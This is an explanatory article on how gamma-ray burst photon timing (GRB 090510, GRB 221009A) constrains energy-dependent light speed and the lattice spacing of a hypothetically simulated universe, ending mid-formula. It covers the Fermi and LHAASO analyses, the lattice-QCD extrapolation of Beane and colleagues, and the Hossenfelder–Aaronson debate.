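# Gamma-ray burst tests of Lorentz invariance and the idea of a lattice-simulated universe

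## How could light from an exploding star bear on whether we live in a simulation?

Gamma-ray bursts are short, very bright flashes of high-energy light from distant galaxies. Some come from the collapse of a massive star, others from the collision of two neutron stars. On 10 May 2009, NASA's Fermi Gamma-ray Space Telescope recorded GRB 090510, a burst probably caused by a collision. Physicists used it to check whether light of every energy travels at the same speed, and found no sign of a difference. They were interested in quantum gravity, the attempt to describe gravity and quantum mechanics in one theory, because some versions of it give space a fine grain. A computer model of space usually has a grain too, so the measurement also bears on one version of the idea that our universe is a computation.

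The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we live in a computer simulation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the simulation argument in 2003. It concludes only that at least one of three propositions is true, and the simulation hypothesis is one of the three. Bostrom (2025) points out in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that a person can accept the argument and reject the hypothesis.

### The inference, step by step

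1. A simulator with finite resources cannot compute what happens at infinitely many points, so it might compute spacetime on a grid, with a fixed distance (the lattice spacing) between neighbouring points.
2. A rigid grid has preferred directions and a smallest length. It therefore breaks Lorentz invariance, the symmetry at the heart of special relativity.
3. On such a grid, light of different energies travels at slightly different speeds.
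4. The differences are tiny, but over billions of years of travel they could add up to a lag that a telescope can time.
5. Astronomers have timed the light of distant bursts and have found no such lag.
6. So if our universe runs on a grid of this kind, the grid is too fine for these observations to reveal.

The result is an upper limit on the lattice spacing, so a finer grid always remains possible. In *Bounds on QCA Lattice Spacing from Data on Lorentz Violation*, a study of how light would move on a lattice, Mlodinow and Brun (2025) note more generally that no experiment can tell a continuous spacetime from a discrete one if the spacing is small enough.

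In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) argue that if the universe is finite, then any simulators have finite resources, so the lattice spacing cannot be zero. This is a fair reason to expect some limit on detail, but a much weaker reason to expect an evenly spaced cubic grid. They adopt that grid because physicists today use such grids to simulate the strong nuclear force.

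### Lorentz invariance, and why a cubic grid breaks it

Lorentz invariance means that the laws of physics, including the speed of light in a vacuum, are the same in all directions and for all observers moving at constant velocity. Someone in a fast spaceship and someone on the ground both measure the speed of light as c, about 300,000 kilometres per second. But they measure different energies for the light, because flying towards the source raises the energy the traveller measures for each photon (a single particle of light), and flying away lowers it.

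Observers moving relative to each other can measure different energies for the same photon, but relativity gives it the speed c for all of them. If a photon's speed depended on its energy, we would have to choose which observer's measurement of the energy determines the speed, and any choice would single out one state of motion as special.

A grid singles out one observer, as the theoretical physicist Sabine Hossenfelder explains in *Dear Dr B* (2016), a post on her blog Backreaction. Suppose a cubic lattice is at rest relative to you, and Alice flies past at high speed. Moving objects contract along their direction of motion, so Alice sees a lattice of squashed boxes. Neither of you is wrong, but only you see cubes, and the outcome of anything that interacts with the lattice will depend on how fast it moves relative to you.

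A wave's speed on a grid can also depend on its direction. Neighbouring points of a cubic grid are one spacing apart along an axis and about 1.73 spacings apart along the long diagonal of a cell, so there is no reason for a wave to travel equally fast in both directions. In Mlodinow and Brun's model, light travels at exactly c along the axes and slightly faster or slower in most other directions.

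A grid distorts short waves more than long ones. A computer that stores a wave only at grid points has to estimate the wave's slope from the difference between neighbouring values. This estimate is almost perfect when the wave stretches over thousands of points, but with only a few points from one crest to the next, it misses much of the curve and the computed wave moves at the wrong speed. A wave shorter than two grid spacings can't be distinguished from a longer one, because both have the same values at the grid points.

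According to the formula that Beane and colleagues give for light on their lattice, a wave travelling along an axis with a wavelength of 1,000 lattice spacings is slower than c by about one part in 100,000. The difference grows to one part in 1,000 at 100 spacings and about 9% at ten. Because more energetic light has a shorter wavelength, the lattice's effect would appear first in the most energetic photons.

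This reasoning applies to regular grids, but not to every kind of graininess. One exception, according to Backreaction, is causal set theory, in which spacetime consists of unconnected points scattered at random. Such points have no axes and look the same, on average, to every moving observer.

### The Planck scale

Physicists who look for a grainy structure in space usually start from the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, and the corresponding Planck energy, 1.22 × 10¹⁹ GeV. Both combine the speed of light, the strength of gravity and Planck's constant, which sets the size of quantum effects. They mark the scale at which physicists expect quantum effects on spacetime to become strong.

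A GeV is a billion electronvolts, slightly more than the energy equivalent of a proton's mass. A single particle with the Planck energy would carry roughly as much energy as the chemical energy in a full tank of petrol. The Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator, reaches about 1.4 × 10⁴ GeV. The most energetic cosmic rays, particles that strike the atmosphere from space, reach about 10¹¹ GeV, which Mlodinow and Brun note is still short of the Planck energy by a factor of 10⁸. Nobody is going to probe the Planck scale directly, so the tests look for faint traces of it at lower energies.

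The Planck length need not conflict with relativity by itself, although people often think it must. It is a combination of constants on which all observers agree, and it does not contract like a ruler. The conflict arises when objects of that length, such as the cells of a grid, fill space. A simulator's grid could have any spacing, although people often assume it would be the Planck length. That length is a natural guess for graininess that comes from gravity, but Beane and colleagues consider simulation grids many orders of magnitude coarser.

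### How the speed would depend on energy

Physicists write the possible effect in a general form that does not commit them to any particular theory of spacetime:

v = c [1 − s · (n + 1)/2 · (E / E_QG,n)ⁿ]

- v is the speed of the photon and c the ordinary speed of light.
- E is the photon's energy.
- E_QG,n is the quantum-gravity scale, the energy that sets the size of the effect. The higher it is, the smaller the effect. Observers try to push up the lowest value that their data allow.
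- s is +1 if energetic photons are slower than c and −1 if they are faster.
- n says how steeply the effect grows. For n = 1 it grows with the energy (a linear effect), and for n = 2 with the square of the energy (a quadratic effect).

When E is far below E_QG,n, the expression in brackets is almost exactly 1, so the effect could exist without anyone having noticed it in a laboratory.

The value of n makes an enormous difference. Take a photon of 12.2 GeV and set E_QG,n equal to the Planck energy, so that E / E_QG,n is 10⁻¹⁸. Let s be +1, and let the photon race a low-energy one for 7.3 billion years, or 2.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds. (The calculation leaves out the expansion of the universe, which would lengthen the lag.)

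| | Loss of speed, as a fraction of c | Lag on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Linear effect (n = 1) | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.23 seconds |
| Quadratic effect (n = 2) | 1.5 × 10⁻³⁶ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds |

A space telescope can easily time a linear lag of a quarter of a second, but no instrument could pick the quadratic lag out of a burst. Hossenfelder also noted that only a linear effect would be measurable in Backreaction's *That Photon from GRB090510* (2009), written soon after the first analysis of the burst. This holds for effects whose scale is the Planck energy. A quadratic effect could also produce a lag of 0.23 seconds, but only if its scale were about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ GeV, some 800 million times lower than the Planck energy.

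The value of n matters for the simulation question because it differs between grids. The effect on light is linear in the model of Mlodinow and Brun but quadratic on the lattice of Beane and colleagues. The figures above suggest the quadratic effect, since making the wave ten times shorter, from 1,000 spacings to 100, increased the loss of speed a hundredfold. The well-known statement that GRB 090510 tests relativity "at the Planck scale" concerns linear effects, so it does not automatically apply to the lattice of Beane and colleagues.

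### Why gamma-ray bursts suit the test

Brumfiel's early news report on GRB 090510, *An intergalactic race in space and time*, described short-wavelength gamma rays that might "stumble over the grains" of space. The image is helpful, but it makes the photons sound nearly as small as the grains. A 12.2 GeV photon has a wavelength of about 10⁻¹⁶ metres, or about six billion billion Planck lengths. Planck-sized grains would hardly affect it on any one stretch of its journey, but the test is possible because the journey is so long.

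Light from a typical burst has traveled for a billion years or more, according to *TARDIS*, a NASA page on Fermi's tests of relativity. The lag grows in proportion to the distance, so a burst magnifies it far more than any laboratory could. The lag also grows with the difference in energy between the photons, and bursts emit photons over a very wide range of energies. In GRB 090510, one of the two photons that NASA compares carried a million times more energy than the other.

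Distance and energy would be of little use without a way to judge which photons left the source together. An ordinary star doesn't provide one because it shines steadily. The brightness of a short burst, however, can jump within thousandths of a second, and astronomers can compare the arrival times of high-energy photons with each jump. Sharper jumps allow them to exclude smaller lags.

The test's main weakness is that we don't know exactly when the photons left the source. NASA describes the initial pulse as leaving all at once, but this is a simplification, since a burst may well emit its most energetic photons a little earlier or later than the rest. An observed lag could therefore come from the burst itself or from the journey. The absence of a lag is easier to interpret, because an effect of the journey would go undetected only if the burst happened to emit its photons with an offset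 that cancelled it.

### Who makes the inference

The general argument, which doesn't depend on the burst, comes from Hossenfelder. On her blog Backreaction (2017), she objected that a discretized universe conflicts with special relativity, that the resulting effects need not be small, and that physicists have looked for them and found nothing. She repeated the objection for the website Big Think (2021) and in her 2022 book *Existential Physics*, in a passage that Literary Hub reprinted. Her evidence goes well beyond the timing of light. In 2016 she gave the example that electrons would radiate in empty space if Lorentz invariance failed. Nobody has observed such radiation, and she mentioned dozens of other particle interactions that physicists have checked.

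The computer scientist Scott Aaronson disagreed with her in *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*. He argued that Lorentz invariance poses no special difficulty for the simulation hypothesis, and advised critics to "blame it for being unfalsifiable rather than for being falsified". Ideas from quantum gravity suggest that a finite number of qubits (units of quantum information), around 10¹²², could describe the whole observable universe. The smooth spacetime of relativity would then emerge from the qubits as an approximation, and a computer could in principle simulate it.

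Hossenfelder replied in the comments that she had claimed only that nobody knows how to do such a simulation, not that it was impossible. She added that people who say we live in one should first show how to do it.

The two agree about the crude grid. Aaronson's *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?* lists spacetime "pixels" that openly violate Lorentz and rotational symmetry among the things that physicists would have noticed long ago. They disagree about how much of the simulation hypothesis is ruled out along with the pixels. Aaronson has the better case, since the hypothesis does not specify a method of computation.

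No author appears to have connected GRB 090510 itself to the simulation hypothesis. Hossenfelder's 2009 post on the burst is about quantum gravity and does not mention simulation, and her later posts on simulation do not name any burst. Mlodinow and Brun reason from burst timing to a lattice spacing, but they ask whether spacetime is fundamentally discrete. Beane and colleagues connect a lattice to a simulated universe, but draw their main limit from cosmic rays. The six steps above combine these two literatures, so the full argument should not be attributed to anyone.

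The closest thing to a precedent involves a different burst, GRB 041219A, and the polarisation of its light (the direction in which the waves oscillate) rather than its timing. The Centauri Dreams blog post *Spacetime Beyond the Planck Scale* (2011) discussed that measurement alongside the physicist Brian Greene's thoughts on a discrete, computable universe. The post did not address the simulation hypothesis, but a reader did in the comments, joking that either we are evidently not in a simulation run by some alien junior academic on a research grant, or the grant paid for very high resolution.

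## What did Fermi measure in GRB 090510, and how firm is the limit?

Both of Fermi's instruments detected GRB 090510. The Gamma-ray Burst Monitor records photons from 8 thousand electronvolts (keV) to 40 million electronvolts (MeV), and the Large Area Telescope records more energetic ones. In *A limit on the variation of the speed of light*, Abdo, Ackermann and colleagues (2009) counted seven pulses in the monitor's data. A dim spike came first and triggered the instruments. The signal then fell back to the background level until the main burst began, 0.53 seconds after the trigger. The main burst lasted about half a second. Photons above 100 MeV started to arrive in numbers at 0.63 seconds, and at 0.829 seconds, during the last of the seven pulses, the telescope detected a single photon of about 31 GeV.

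The limit depends heavily on that one photon, and cosmic rays that hit the telescope can look like photons. Vasileiou, Jacholkowska and colleagues (2013) report in *Constraints on Lorentz Invariance Violation from Fermi-Large Area Telescope Observations* that a supposed 106 GeV photon in data from an earlier burst was actually a cosmic ray. The 31 GeV event looks secure, because its direction and timing match GRB 090510 at more than five standard deviations. Its energy is less certain, with a likely range of 28 to 36 GeV.

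Three and a half days after the burst, astronomers on the ground measured its redshift as 0.903. This means the universe has grown by a factor of 1.903 since the light left the source about 7.3 billion years ago.

### The first method: sharpening the light curve

If higher-energy light travels more slowly, a flash that is sharp at its source will arrive smeared out, with the most energetic photons last. A method called DisCan, short for "dispersion cancellation", tries to undo this smearing. The analyst picks a trial lag, say 10 milliseconds per GeV, moves every photon earlier by that lag times the photon's energy, and measures how sharp the light curve (brightness over time) has become. The analyst repeats this with many positive and negative lags, and the lag that gives the sharpest curve is the best estimate of the real one.

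Abdo and colleagues applied DisCan to photons between 35 MeV and 31 GeV from the most intense part of the burst. They found no lag distinguishable from chance and ruled out lags above 30 milliseconds per GeV, in either direction, with 99% confidence. The limit is this tight because the spikes in the high-energy light were at most a few tens of milliseconds wide, according to *Constraining Lorentz Invariance Violation with Fermi* (2010).

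To turn a lag into a quantum-gravity scale, we need to know how much delay builds up on the way. For a linear effect, and a photon much more energetic than the ones it is compared with, the delay is

Δt = (E / E_QG,1) × T, with T = (1/H₀) ∫₀ᶻ (1 + z′) / √(Ω_m(1 + z′)³ + Ω_Λ) dz′

Here z is the redshift of the burst, H₀ is the present expansion rate of the universe, and Ω_m and Ω_Λ are the fractions of the universe's energy in matter and dark energy. For GRB 090510, T is about 4.46 × 10¹⁷ seconds, or 14 billion years. This is nearly twice the photons' actual travel time, because they had more energy early in the journey and the expansion of space stretched the lag that had already built up.

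If E_QG,1 equals the Planck energy, the formula gives a lag of 36.5 milliseconds per GeV. The data allow at most 30, so E_QG,1 must be at least 36.5/30 = 1.22 times the Planck energy.

### The second method: timing one photon

The other method uses only the 31 GeV photon and an assumption about when it left. Nobody had ever detected a high-energy photon from a burst before the low-energy light began, so the team assumed that this one left no earlier than the start of the first dim spike, 30 milliseconds before the trigger. The photon arrived 829 milliseconds after the trigger, so it can have been delayed by at most 859 milliseconds on the way.

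To be cautious, the team used the lower end of the likely energy range, 28 GeV. A linear effect at exactly the Planck energy would delay such a photon by

Δt = (28 GeV / 1.22 × 10¹⁹ GeV) × 4.46 × 10¹⁷ s ≈ 1.02 s

This is more than the 0.859 seconds available, so the scale must be at least 1.02/0.859 = 1.19 Planck energies. The near agreement with DisCan is reassuring because the two methods use the data differently. DisCan needs no starting time, and the second method needs no sharp spikes in the high-energy light.

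A later departure leaves less room for a delay and gives a stronger limit. Abdo and colleagues argue that a source bright enough to emit a 31 GeV photon should emit many less energetic photons along with it. A linear effect would delay those much less, so their arrival marks the time of departure. This reasoning leads to a series of limits:

| Assumption about when the 31 GeV photon left | Longest possible delay | Lower limit on E_QG,1, in Planck energies |
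|---|---|---|
| Not before the first dim spike | 859 ms | 1.19 |
| Not before the main low-energy emission | 299 ms | 3.42 |
| Not before the main emission above 0.1 GeV | 199 ms | 5.12 |
| Not before the main emission above 1 GeV | 99 ms | 10.0 |
| Together with the last low-energy pulse | 10 ms | 102 |

The limits become more sensitive to small choices further down the table. An August 2009 preprint, *Testing Einstein's special relativity with Fermi's short hard gamma-ray burst GRB090510*, puts the start of the emission above 0.1 GeV later by 18 milliseconds and gives a limit of 5.63 instead of 5.12. The limit of 10.0 depends on a few photons. The limit of 102 requires the 31 GeV photon and the last pulse to have a common origin, which the team considers likely but "not very secure".

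That common origin is open to dispute. *Fermi/LAT Gamma Ray Burst emission models and jet properties* (2010) proposes that the high-energy light was an early afterglow, produced as the ejected material began to slow down. The match with a low-energy pulse could then be a coincidence. Under this interpretation, the lower limit on the scale is 5 Planck masses, which is still above the Planck energy.

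All of these figures are for linear effects (n = 1). Abdo and colleagues write that models with n > 1, which include quadratic ones, "are not significantly constrained by our results".

### An earlier flash?

If the photon left before the first dim spike, the limit of 1.19 weakens in proportion to the extra delay. A year after the *Nature* paper, its co-author Eleonora Troja found a possible reason to think it might have. *Precursors of short gamma-ray bursts* (Troja, Rosswog and Gehrels, 2010), a search for faint flashes before short bursts, reported one about 13 seconds before GRB 090510 in data from NASA's Swift satellite. They put the probability that it was a background fluctuation below one in 100,000.

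If the 31 GeV photon left with this flash, its delay could be as long as 13.3 seconds, and the limit falls from 1.19 to 0.09 Planck energies. With the more conservative energy estimate of 28 GeV, it would be 0.08. The DisCan limit stays at 1.22.

It is unclear whether the flash was real. Fermi's monitor showed nothing significant at that moment. Suzaku and Konus-Wind showed no excess either, but their data were too coarse to reveal a short flash. Minaev and Pozanenko (2016), in *Precursors of Short Gamma-Ray Bursts in the SPI-ACS/INTEGRAL Experiment*, found no trace of it in data from the INTEGRAL satellite and suggested that it might be a background fluctuation. The INTEGRAL non-detection is weak evidence against the flash, because the flash was brightest between 15 and 50 keV and the INTEGRAL detector responds only above about 80 keV. Fermi's non-detection is stronger evidence because its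 monitor covers the flash's energies, although Troja and colleagues note that the monitor has a smaller effective area than Swift's detector.

Even if the flash was real, the 31 GeV photon probably didn't leave with it. A faint flash of low-energy light would have had to produce such a photon, and the photon would have had to arrive 13 seconds later, by coincidence during a narrow pulse of the main burst. We can't exclude this from the arrival time of one photon, so the DisCan limit is the firmer of the two.

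### Delays that begin in the burst

According to the August preprint, the bulk of the photons above 30 MeV from GRB 090510 arrived 258 milliseconds after those below 1 MeV. A delay that built up during the journey in proportion to photon energy cannot explain this lag, because 0.26 seconds at 100 MeV would become about 80 seconds at 31 GeV, and the team found no further lag among the photons above 30 MeV. The high-energy emission apparently started later than the low-energy emission.

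Vasileiou and colleagues tried to allow for delays of this kind. They reanalysed GRB 090510 and three other Fermi bursts with three methods:

- One calculates the lag per GeV for every pair of photons and looks for the most common value.
- Another sharpens the light curve, much as DisCan does.
- The last takes the light curve of the less energetic photons as a template and tests how far the more energetic ones depart from it.

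For light that travels slower at higher energies, the highest linear limit was 7.6 Planck energies, or 9.3 × 10¹⁹ GeV, and the highest quadratic limit was 1.3 × 10¹¹ GeV. Later papers often quote these numbers, but both are at 95% confidence and neither accounts for delays that arise in the burst itself. At 99.5% confidence, the method that produced the linear limit of 7.6 Planck energies gives only 1.3 Planck energies.

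Some of the limits from the other bursts were suspiciously strong. In GRB 090926A, a single 3 GeV photon that arrived half a second before the main pulse produced one such limit. The team therefore made a second set of estimates that allowed each burst a lag of its own, as large as the data permitted and in the form that weakened the limits most. For GRB 090510, the linear limit fell to 1.8 Planck energies and the quadratic one to 4.0 × 10¹⁰ GeV, both still at 95% confidence.

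A linear effect at the Planck energy remains excluded under pessimistic assumptions, though by a factor of about two rather than seven. The limit applies to effects that change the speed of all photons of a given energy equally, not to theories in which the speed varies at random from photon to photon. If the speed depends on polarisation instead, polarisation measurements give far stronger limits than timing does.

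### A claim that light does slow down

Bo-Qiang Ma and colleagues argue from the arrival times of energetic photons in gamma-ray bursts that the speed of light does vary, with a linear scale of about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ GeV. Their papers include *Light speed variation from gamma ray burst GRB 160509A* (2016).

This scale is 34 times lower than the Planck energy, so the delays would be 34 times longer than in the calculation above. A 28 GeV photon from GRB 090510 would arrive about 35 seconds late. It would therefore have to have left the source 35 seconds before the low-energy light that arrived with it, long before even the disputed flash.

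One photon leaving early would not be enough, either. The lag would be 1.2 seconds per GeV, about 40 times the DisCan limit, and would smear the narrow spikes beyond recognition. The spikes would be sharp on Earth only if the burst had emitted photons of every energy early by the amount needed to cancel their lag.

Delays in the bursts themselves are a simpler explanation for a positive signal. Vasileiou and colleagues simulated bursts whose mix of energies changed from pulse to pulse, with no effect from the light's journey, and their methods typically detected such an effect anyway. High-energy emission also tends to start late in the bursts that Fermi detects. Anyone who claims a real variation in the speed of light with energy has to separate it from these delays and explain why it is absent from GRB 090510.

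### Limits since 2013

The next large step came from LHAASO, a ground-based observatory 4,410 metres up in the mountains of Sichuan, which detects the showers of particles that gamma rays produce in the atmosphere. GRB 221009A, the brightest burst on record, occurred in its field of view on 9 October 2022. LHAASO detected more than 64,000 photons between 0.2 and 7 TeV (a TeV is 1,000 GeV) in a little over an hour.

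Cao, Aharonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stringent Tests of Lorentz Invariance Violation from LHAASO Observations of GRB 221009A*, sorted these events into ten groups by how many detector cells each had set off, a rough measure of energy. They compared the light curves of the groups directly, and also fitted them with a model that included an unknown lag. Neither method revealed a significant lag. The fitted model gave the stronger limits, which appear here next to those from GRB 090510:

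| Analysis (slower-light case) | Burst | Linear limit, E_QG,1 | Quadratic limit, E_QG,2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdo and colleagues | GRB 090510 | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ GeV | none given |
| Vasileiou and colleagues | GRB 090510 | 9.3 × 10¹⁹ GeV | 1.3 × 10¹¹ GeV |
| The same, allowing for delays in the burst | GRB 090510 | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV | 4.0 × 10¹⁰ GeV |
| Cao and colleagues | GRB 221009A | 1.0 × 10²⁰ GeV | 6.9 × 10¹¹ GeV |

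The linear limit from LHAASO is about 8 Planck energies, which the paper's abstract rounds up to 10. It barely improves on the 2013 figure because two disadvantages nearly cancelled the benefit of far more energetic photons. GRB 221009A was much closer, at redshift 0.151, so a lag had less time to build up. Its TeV light was also an afterglow that changed over seconds, without the sharp spikes of GRB 090510. In the quadratic case, the lag grows with the square of the photon energy, so the higher energies help more and the limit rises by a factor of five. The result also draws on thousands of photons, which makes it less sensitive to a single unusual one.

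In *Constraints on Lorentz Invariance Violation from GRB 221009A Using the DisCan Method*, Xi and Shu (2025) applied DisCan to LHAASO's data on the burst. For slower light, they found a linear limit of 5.4 × 10¹⁹ GeV, about half that of Cao and colleagues, and a quadratic limit of 1.0 × 10¹³ GeV, about 14 times higher than theirs. These two limits are hard to reconcile. By the standard formulas, the linear limit allows a 7 TeV photon to arrive about nine seconds late, while the quadratic limit allows only 0.06 seconds, even though both limits come from the same method and the same photons. Until someone explains the difference, Cao and colleagues' quadratic limit of 6.9 × 10¹¹ GeV is safer.

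The same burst has also produced a possible hint of a real effect. *The 300 TeV photon from GRB 221009A* (2025) considers a photon of roughly 300 TeV that arrived 4,310 seconds after the paper's reference time for the burst. If the photon arrived late because it travelled more slowly, it was delayed in transit by at least 1,437 seconds, at 99% confidence. A linear effect cannot easily explain such a delay, because the paper takes the lag between photons of 0.3 and 5 TeV to be less than 3.5 seconds, which scales linearly to less than about 220 seconds at 300 TeV.

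A quadratic effect could explain the photon's arrival time if its scale were roughly 2 × 10¹² GeV, which is consistent with the limit of Cao and colleagues but ruled out by that of Xi and Shu. However, this is only one photon, and nobody knows independently when it was emitted.

*Lorentz-Invariance Violation with neutrinos from gamma-ray bursts using IceCube High-Energy Starting Events* (2026) extends the search from light to neutrinos, nearly massless particles that the IceCube detector records in the Antarctic ice. Such a test concerns the speed of neutrinos, which need not vary with energy in the same way as the speed of light.

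## How coarse a lattice do the observations exclude?

To turn a limit on the speed of light into a limit on a grid, we need equations for how light moves on that grid. Beane and colleagues give these equations for the kind of grid that physicists already use. They also derive limits from the magnetism of particles and from cosmic rays.

### From nuclear physics to a simulated universe

The strong nuclear force holds quarks together inside protons and neutrons. Physicists cannot solve the equations of this force (quantum chromodynamics, or QCD) exactly, so they solve them numerically on a four-dimensional grid of points in space and time, a technique called lattice QCD. In 2012 the simulated regions were a few femtometres wide (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres), about the size of a small atomic nucleus, with points roughly a tenth of a femtometre apart.

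The computing required grows roughly as L⁵/b⁶, where L is the width of the region and b is the lattice spacing. Doubling the width therefore takes 32 times as much computing, and halving the spacing takes 64 times as much. Beane and colleagues extrapolated the growth of these calculations since 1999 to regions the size of a cell and then of a human being. They argue that, in this sense, lattice QCD may be the beginning of universe simulation.

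They then assume that our universe is an early simulation, programmed much as physicists program theirs today. It runs on a rigid cubic grid and uses the simplest available equations for matter. Physicists call these equations "unimproved" because they lack the extra terms that cancel the largest errors caused by the grid spacing. Such terms are easy to add, and Beane and colleagues concede that probably only the very earliest simulations would do without them.

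### Limits from magnetism

Electrons and muons (heavier relatives of the electron) behave like tiny magnets. On the unimproved grid, each magnet is slightly too strong, by an amount proportional to the particle's mass times the lattice spacing b. In 2012 the measured magnetism of the muon exceeded the theoretical prediction by about 3.6 standard deviations. If the grid caused the whole difference, 1/b would be about 3.6 × 10⁷ GeV. A coarser grid would cause a larger difference, so this value is an approximate lower limit on 1/b.

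A better limit comes from the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of electromagnetism. Physicists can infer it from the electron's magnetism or from the recoil of rubidium atoms that absorb light. The grid would shift the electron value but hardly affect the rubidium value. The two values agree, which puts 1/b above about 4 × 10⁸ GeV.

Beane and colleagues say both figures are only estimates, and both depend on the unimproved equations. Their grid would also shift hydrogen's energy levels, but at 1/b = 10⁸ GeV the shift would be about 10⁻²⁶ electronvolts (eV), far too small to measure.

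### The end of the cosmic-ray spectrum

The shortest wave that a grid of spacing b can carry is 2b long, so a particle on the grid cannot have much more energy than 1/b. If b were too large, the most energetic cosmic rays could not exist.

Cosmic rays become much rarer above roughly 5 × 10¹⁹ eV, or 5 × 10¹⁰ GeV. The usual explanation is the GZK cutoff, named after Greisen, Zatsepin and Kuzmin, who predicted it in 1966. A proton above this energy can collide with the faint microwave radiation that fills space, form a short-lived particle called a Δ (delta), and lose energy, so few such protons can reach us from very distant sources.

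The grid could also cause the cutoff. Whether or not it does, it must allow energies up to the cutoff. Setting 1/b equal to the cutoff energy gives a lower limit on 1/b of about 10¹¹ GeV, or a maximum spacing of about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ metres. The preprint gives the cutoff as 6 × 10²⁰ eV, about ten times the usual figure, but the limit is only an order-of-magnitude estimate and fits the usual figure better. Beane and colleagues kept the limit at 10¹¹ GeV in the 2014 journal version.

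If the grid caused the cutoff, the arrival directions of the highest-energy cosmic rays would depend on its shape. For a massless particle of matter, the paper's equation gives a maximum energy of about 1.1/b along a grid axis and 1.9/b along the long diagonal of a cube. The most energetic particles could travel only near the diagonals, so they would arrive from around eight points in the sky, arranged like the corners of a cube. Savage called this "the first testable signature of such an idea" in a news release from the University of Washington. On a finer grid, the pattern would fade, and although the energy at which protons collide with the microwave radiation would still vary with direction, the variation would shrink with the square of the spacing.

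The two largest cosmic-ray observatories have found some unevenness in the directions cosmic rays come from, but none that resembles a cubic pattern. At energies below the cutoff, the Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina has found that more cosmic rays arrive from one side of the sky than the other. A cubic pattern would look the same in opposite directions, so it cannot produce this difference. The Telescope Array in Utah has reported a possible hotspot, a single region with an excess of cosmic rays. Neither group appears to have published a search for the cubic pattern. Such a search would be difficult because particles at these energies are rare and magnetic fields bend their paths.

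Another weakness of the limit is that Beane and colleagues assume a proton obeys the same equation as an elementary particle, although protons are not elementary. A grid would not forbid a fast tennis serve, which carries several times 10¹¹ GeV, because the energy is spread among more than 10²⁵ protons and neutrons. A proton's energy is likewise spread among its quarks and gluons. According to the review *Modern tests of Lorentz invariance*, a proton's departure from relativity should follow from those of its constituents. The true limit on 1/b could therefore be several times lower than 10¹¹ GeV, and lower still if the most energetic cosmic rays are heavier nuclei.

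### From photon timing to lattice spacing

Photons are elementary, so timing them avoids this problem, but Beane and colleagues did not use timing. Neither the preprint nor the journal version of their paper cites the paper by Abdo and colleagues on GRB 090510. The only burst measurement Beane and colleagues cite is Laurent and colleagues' 2011 polarisation limit from GRB 041219A, and they cite it in a passage about theories with a preferred direction in space.

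Nobody appears to have published the conversion from burst timing to this lattice, so what follows is new arithmetic and not a result from any of the papers. It starts from their equation for light on the grid, in units where c and Planck's constant (divided by 2π) equal 1:

sinh²(bE/2) = sin²(bk_x/2) + sin²(bk_y/2) + sin²(bk_z/2)

E is the photon's energy, and k_x, k_y and k_z are the components of its momentum along the grid axes. Both sides contain only even powers of b, so there is no linear effect. For a photon that travels along an axis with momentum k, and with a wavelength much longer than the spacing, the equation reduces to

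E ≈ k [1 − (bk)²/12]

The speed of a pulse of light is the rate at which E changes with k, which gives

v ≈ c [1 − (bE)²/4]

The standard formula for a quadratic effect is v = c [1 − (3/2)(E/E_QG,2)²]. The two match if 1/b = E_QG,2/√6. Along the long diagonal, the loss of speed is (bE)²/6 instead, so 1/b = E_QG,2/3. Light is slower than c in both cases, so the relevant burst limits are those for slower light. Nobody knows how such a grid would be oriented, so the table gives a range from the diagonal to the axis. The last column uses the weaker, diagonal figure.

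| Observation | Lower limit on 1/b, in GeV | Largest spacing allowed, in Planck lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Muon magnetism | 4 × 10⁷ | 340 billion |
| Fine-structure constant | 4 × 10⁸ | 30 billion |
| GRB 090510, allowing for delays in the burst | 1.3–1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 900 million |
| GRB 090510, without that allowance | 4.3–5.3 × 10¹⁰ | 280 million |
| Cosmic-ray cutoff | 10¹¹ | 120 million |
| GRB 221009A (LHAASO) | 2.3–2.8 × 10¹¹ | 53 million |

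The figures for GRB 090510 use the quadratic limits of Vasileiou and colleagues, and those for GRB 221009A use the stronger of two limits from Cao and colleagues. The weaker limit, from a direct comparison of light curves, is 1.6–1.9 × 10¹¹ GeV. All the burst limits are at 95% confidence. The LHAASO limit is close to the cosmic-ray limit, although the two are based on different particles and different effects.

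A grid with a spacing of tens of millions of Planck lengths would therefore have gone undetected. The "Planck-scale" limit from GRB 090510 does not exclude a grid of this kind with a spacing of one Planck length, which would delay the burst's 31 GeV photon by only about 10⁻¹⁸ seconds over the whole journey. A grid with 1/b = 5 × 10¹⁰ GeV would delay the same photon by about 60 milliseconds.

The conversion assumes the spacing stays fixed in metres as the universe expands. If the grid stretched with space, the limit from GRB 090510 would fall by about 30% and the one from GRB 221009A by about 7%. A more serious loophole is that a simulator could add correction terms to the equations for light and cancel the quadratic error. The largest remaining effect would then grow with the fourth power of the energy, and the LHAASO limit on 1/b would drop to around 10⁷ GeV. The cosmic-ray limit would largely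 survive, because even a corrected grid cannot carry waves shorter than two spacings.

The limits are also hard to reconcile with the idea of an early simulation. A spacing of 2 × 10⁻²⁷ metres is about 50 billion times finer than the 0.1 femtometres typical of lattice QCD. If the computing required really grows as 1/b⁶, simulating the same volume on the finer grid would take about 10⁶⁴ times as much. Our universe could still run on such a grid, but its simulators would be very far beyond the stage from which Beane and colleagues extrapolate.

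### Should a grid be much easier to notice?

Some tests of relativity are far more sensitive than photon timing. If protons had a higher top speed than light, a fast enough proton would radiate in empty space. Nobody has observed this radiation, so the two speeds can differ by no more than about one part in 10²³. Beane and colleagues argue that such limits do not apply directly to their lattice, where a particle's speed depends on its momentum and there is no separate top speed for each kind of particle. They searched numerically for proton energies at which the radiation could occur and found none. Part of Hossenfelder's general argument relies on the absence of similar radiation from electrons, so that part is not persuasive for this lattice.

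The strict tests would apply after all if quantum effects gave each kind of particle its own top speed. Collins, Perez and colleagues (2004), in *Lorentz invariance and quantum gravity*, argue that they should. In quantum theory, even a slow particle is influenced by short-lived fluctuations of every wavelength, including those close to the grid spacing, which the grid distorts badly. In a simple model with one kind of matter particle, these fluctuations multiply the top speed of a second particle by about 1 + ξ/4, where

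ξ = (g²/6π²) [1 + 2 ∫₀^∞ x f′(x)² dx]

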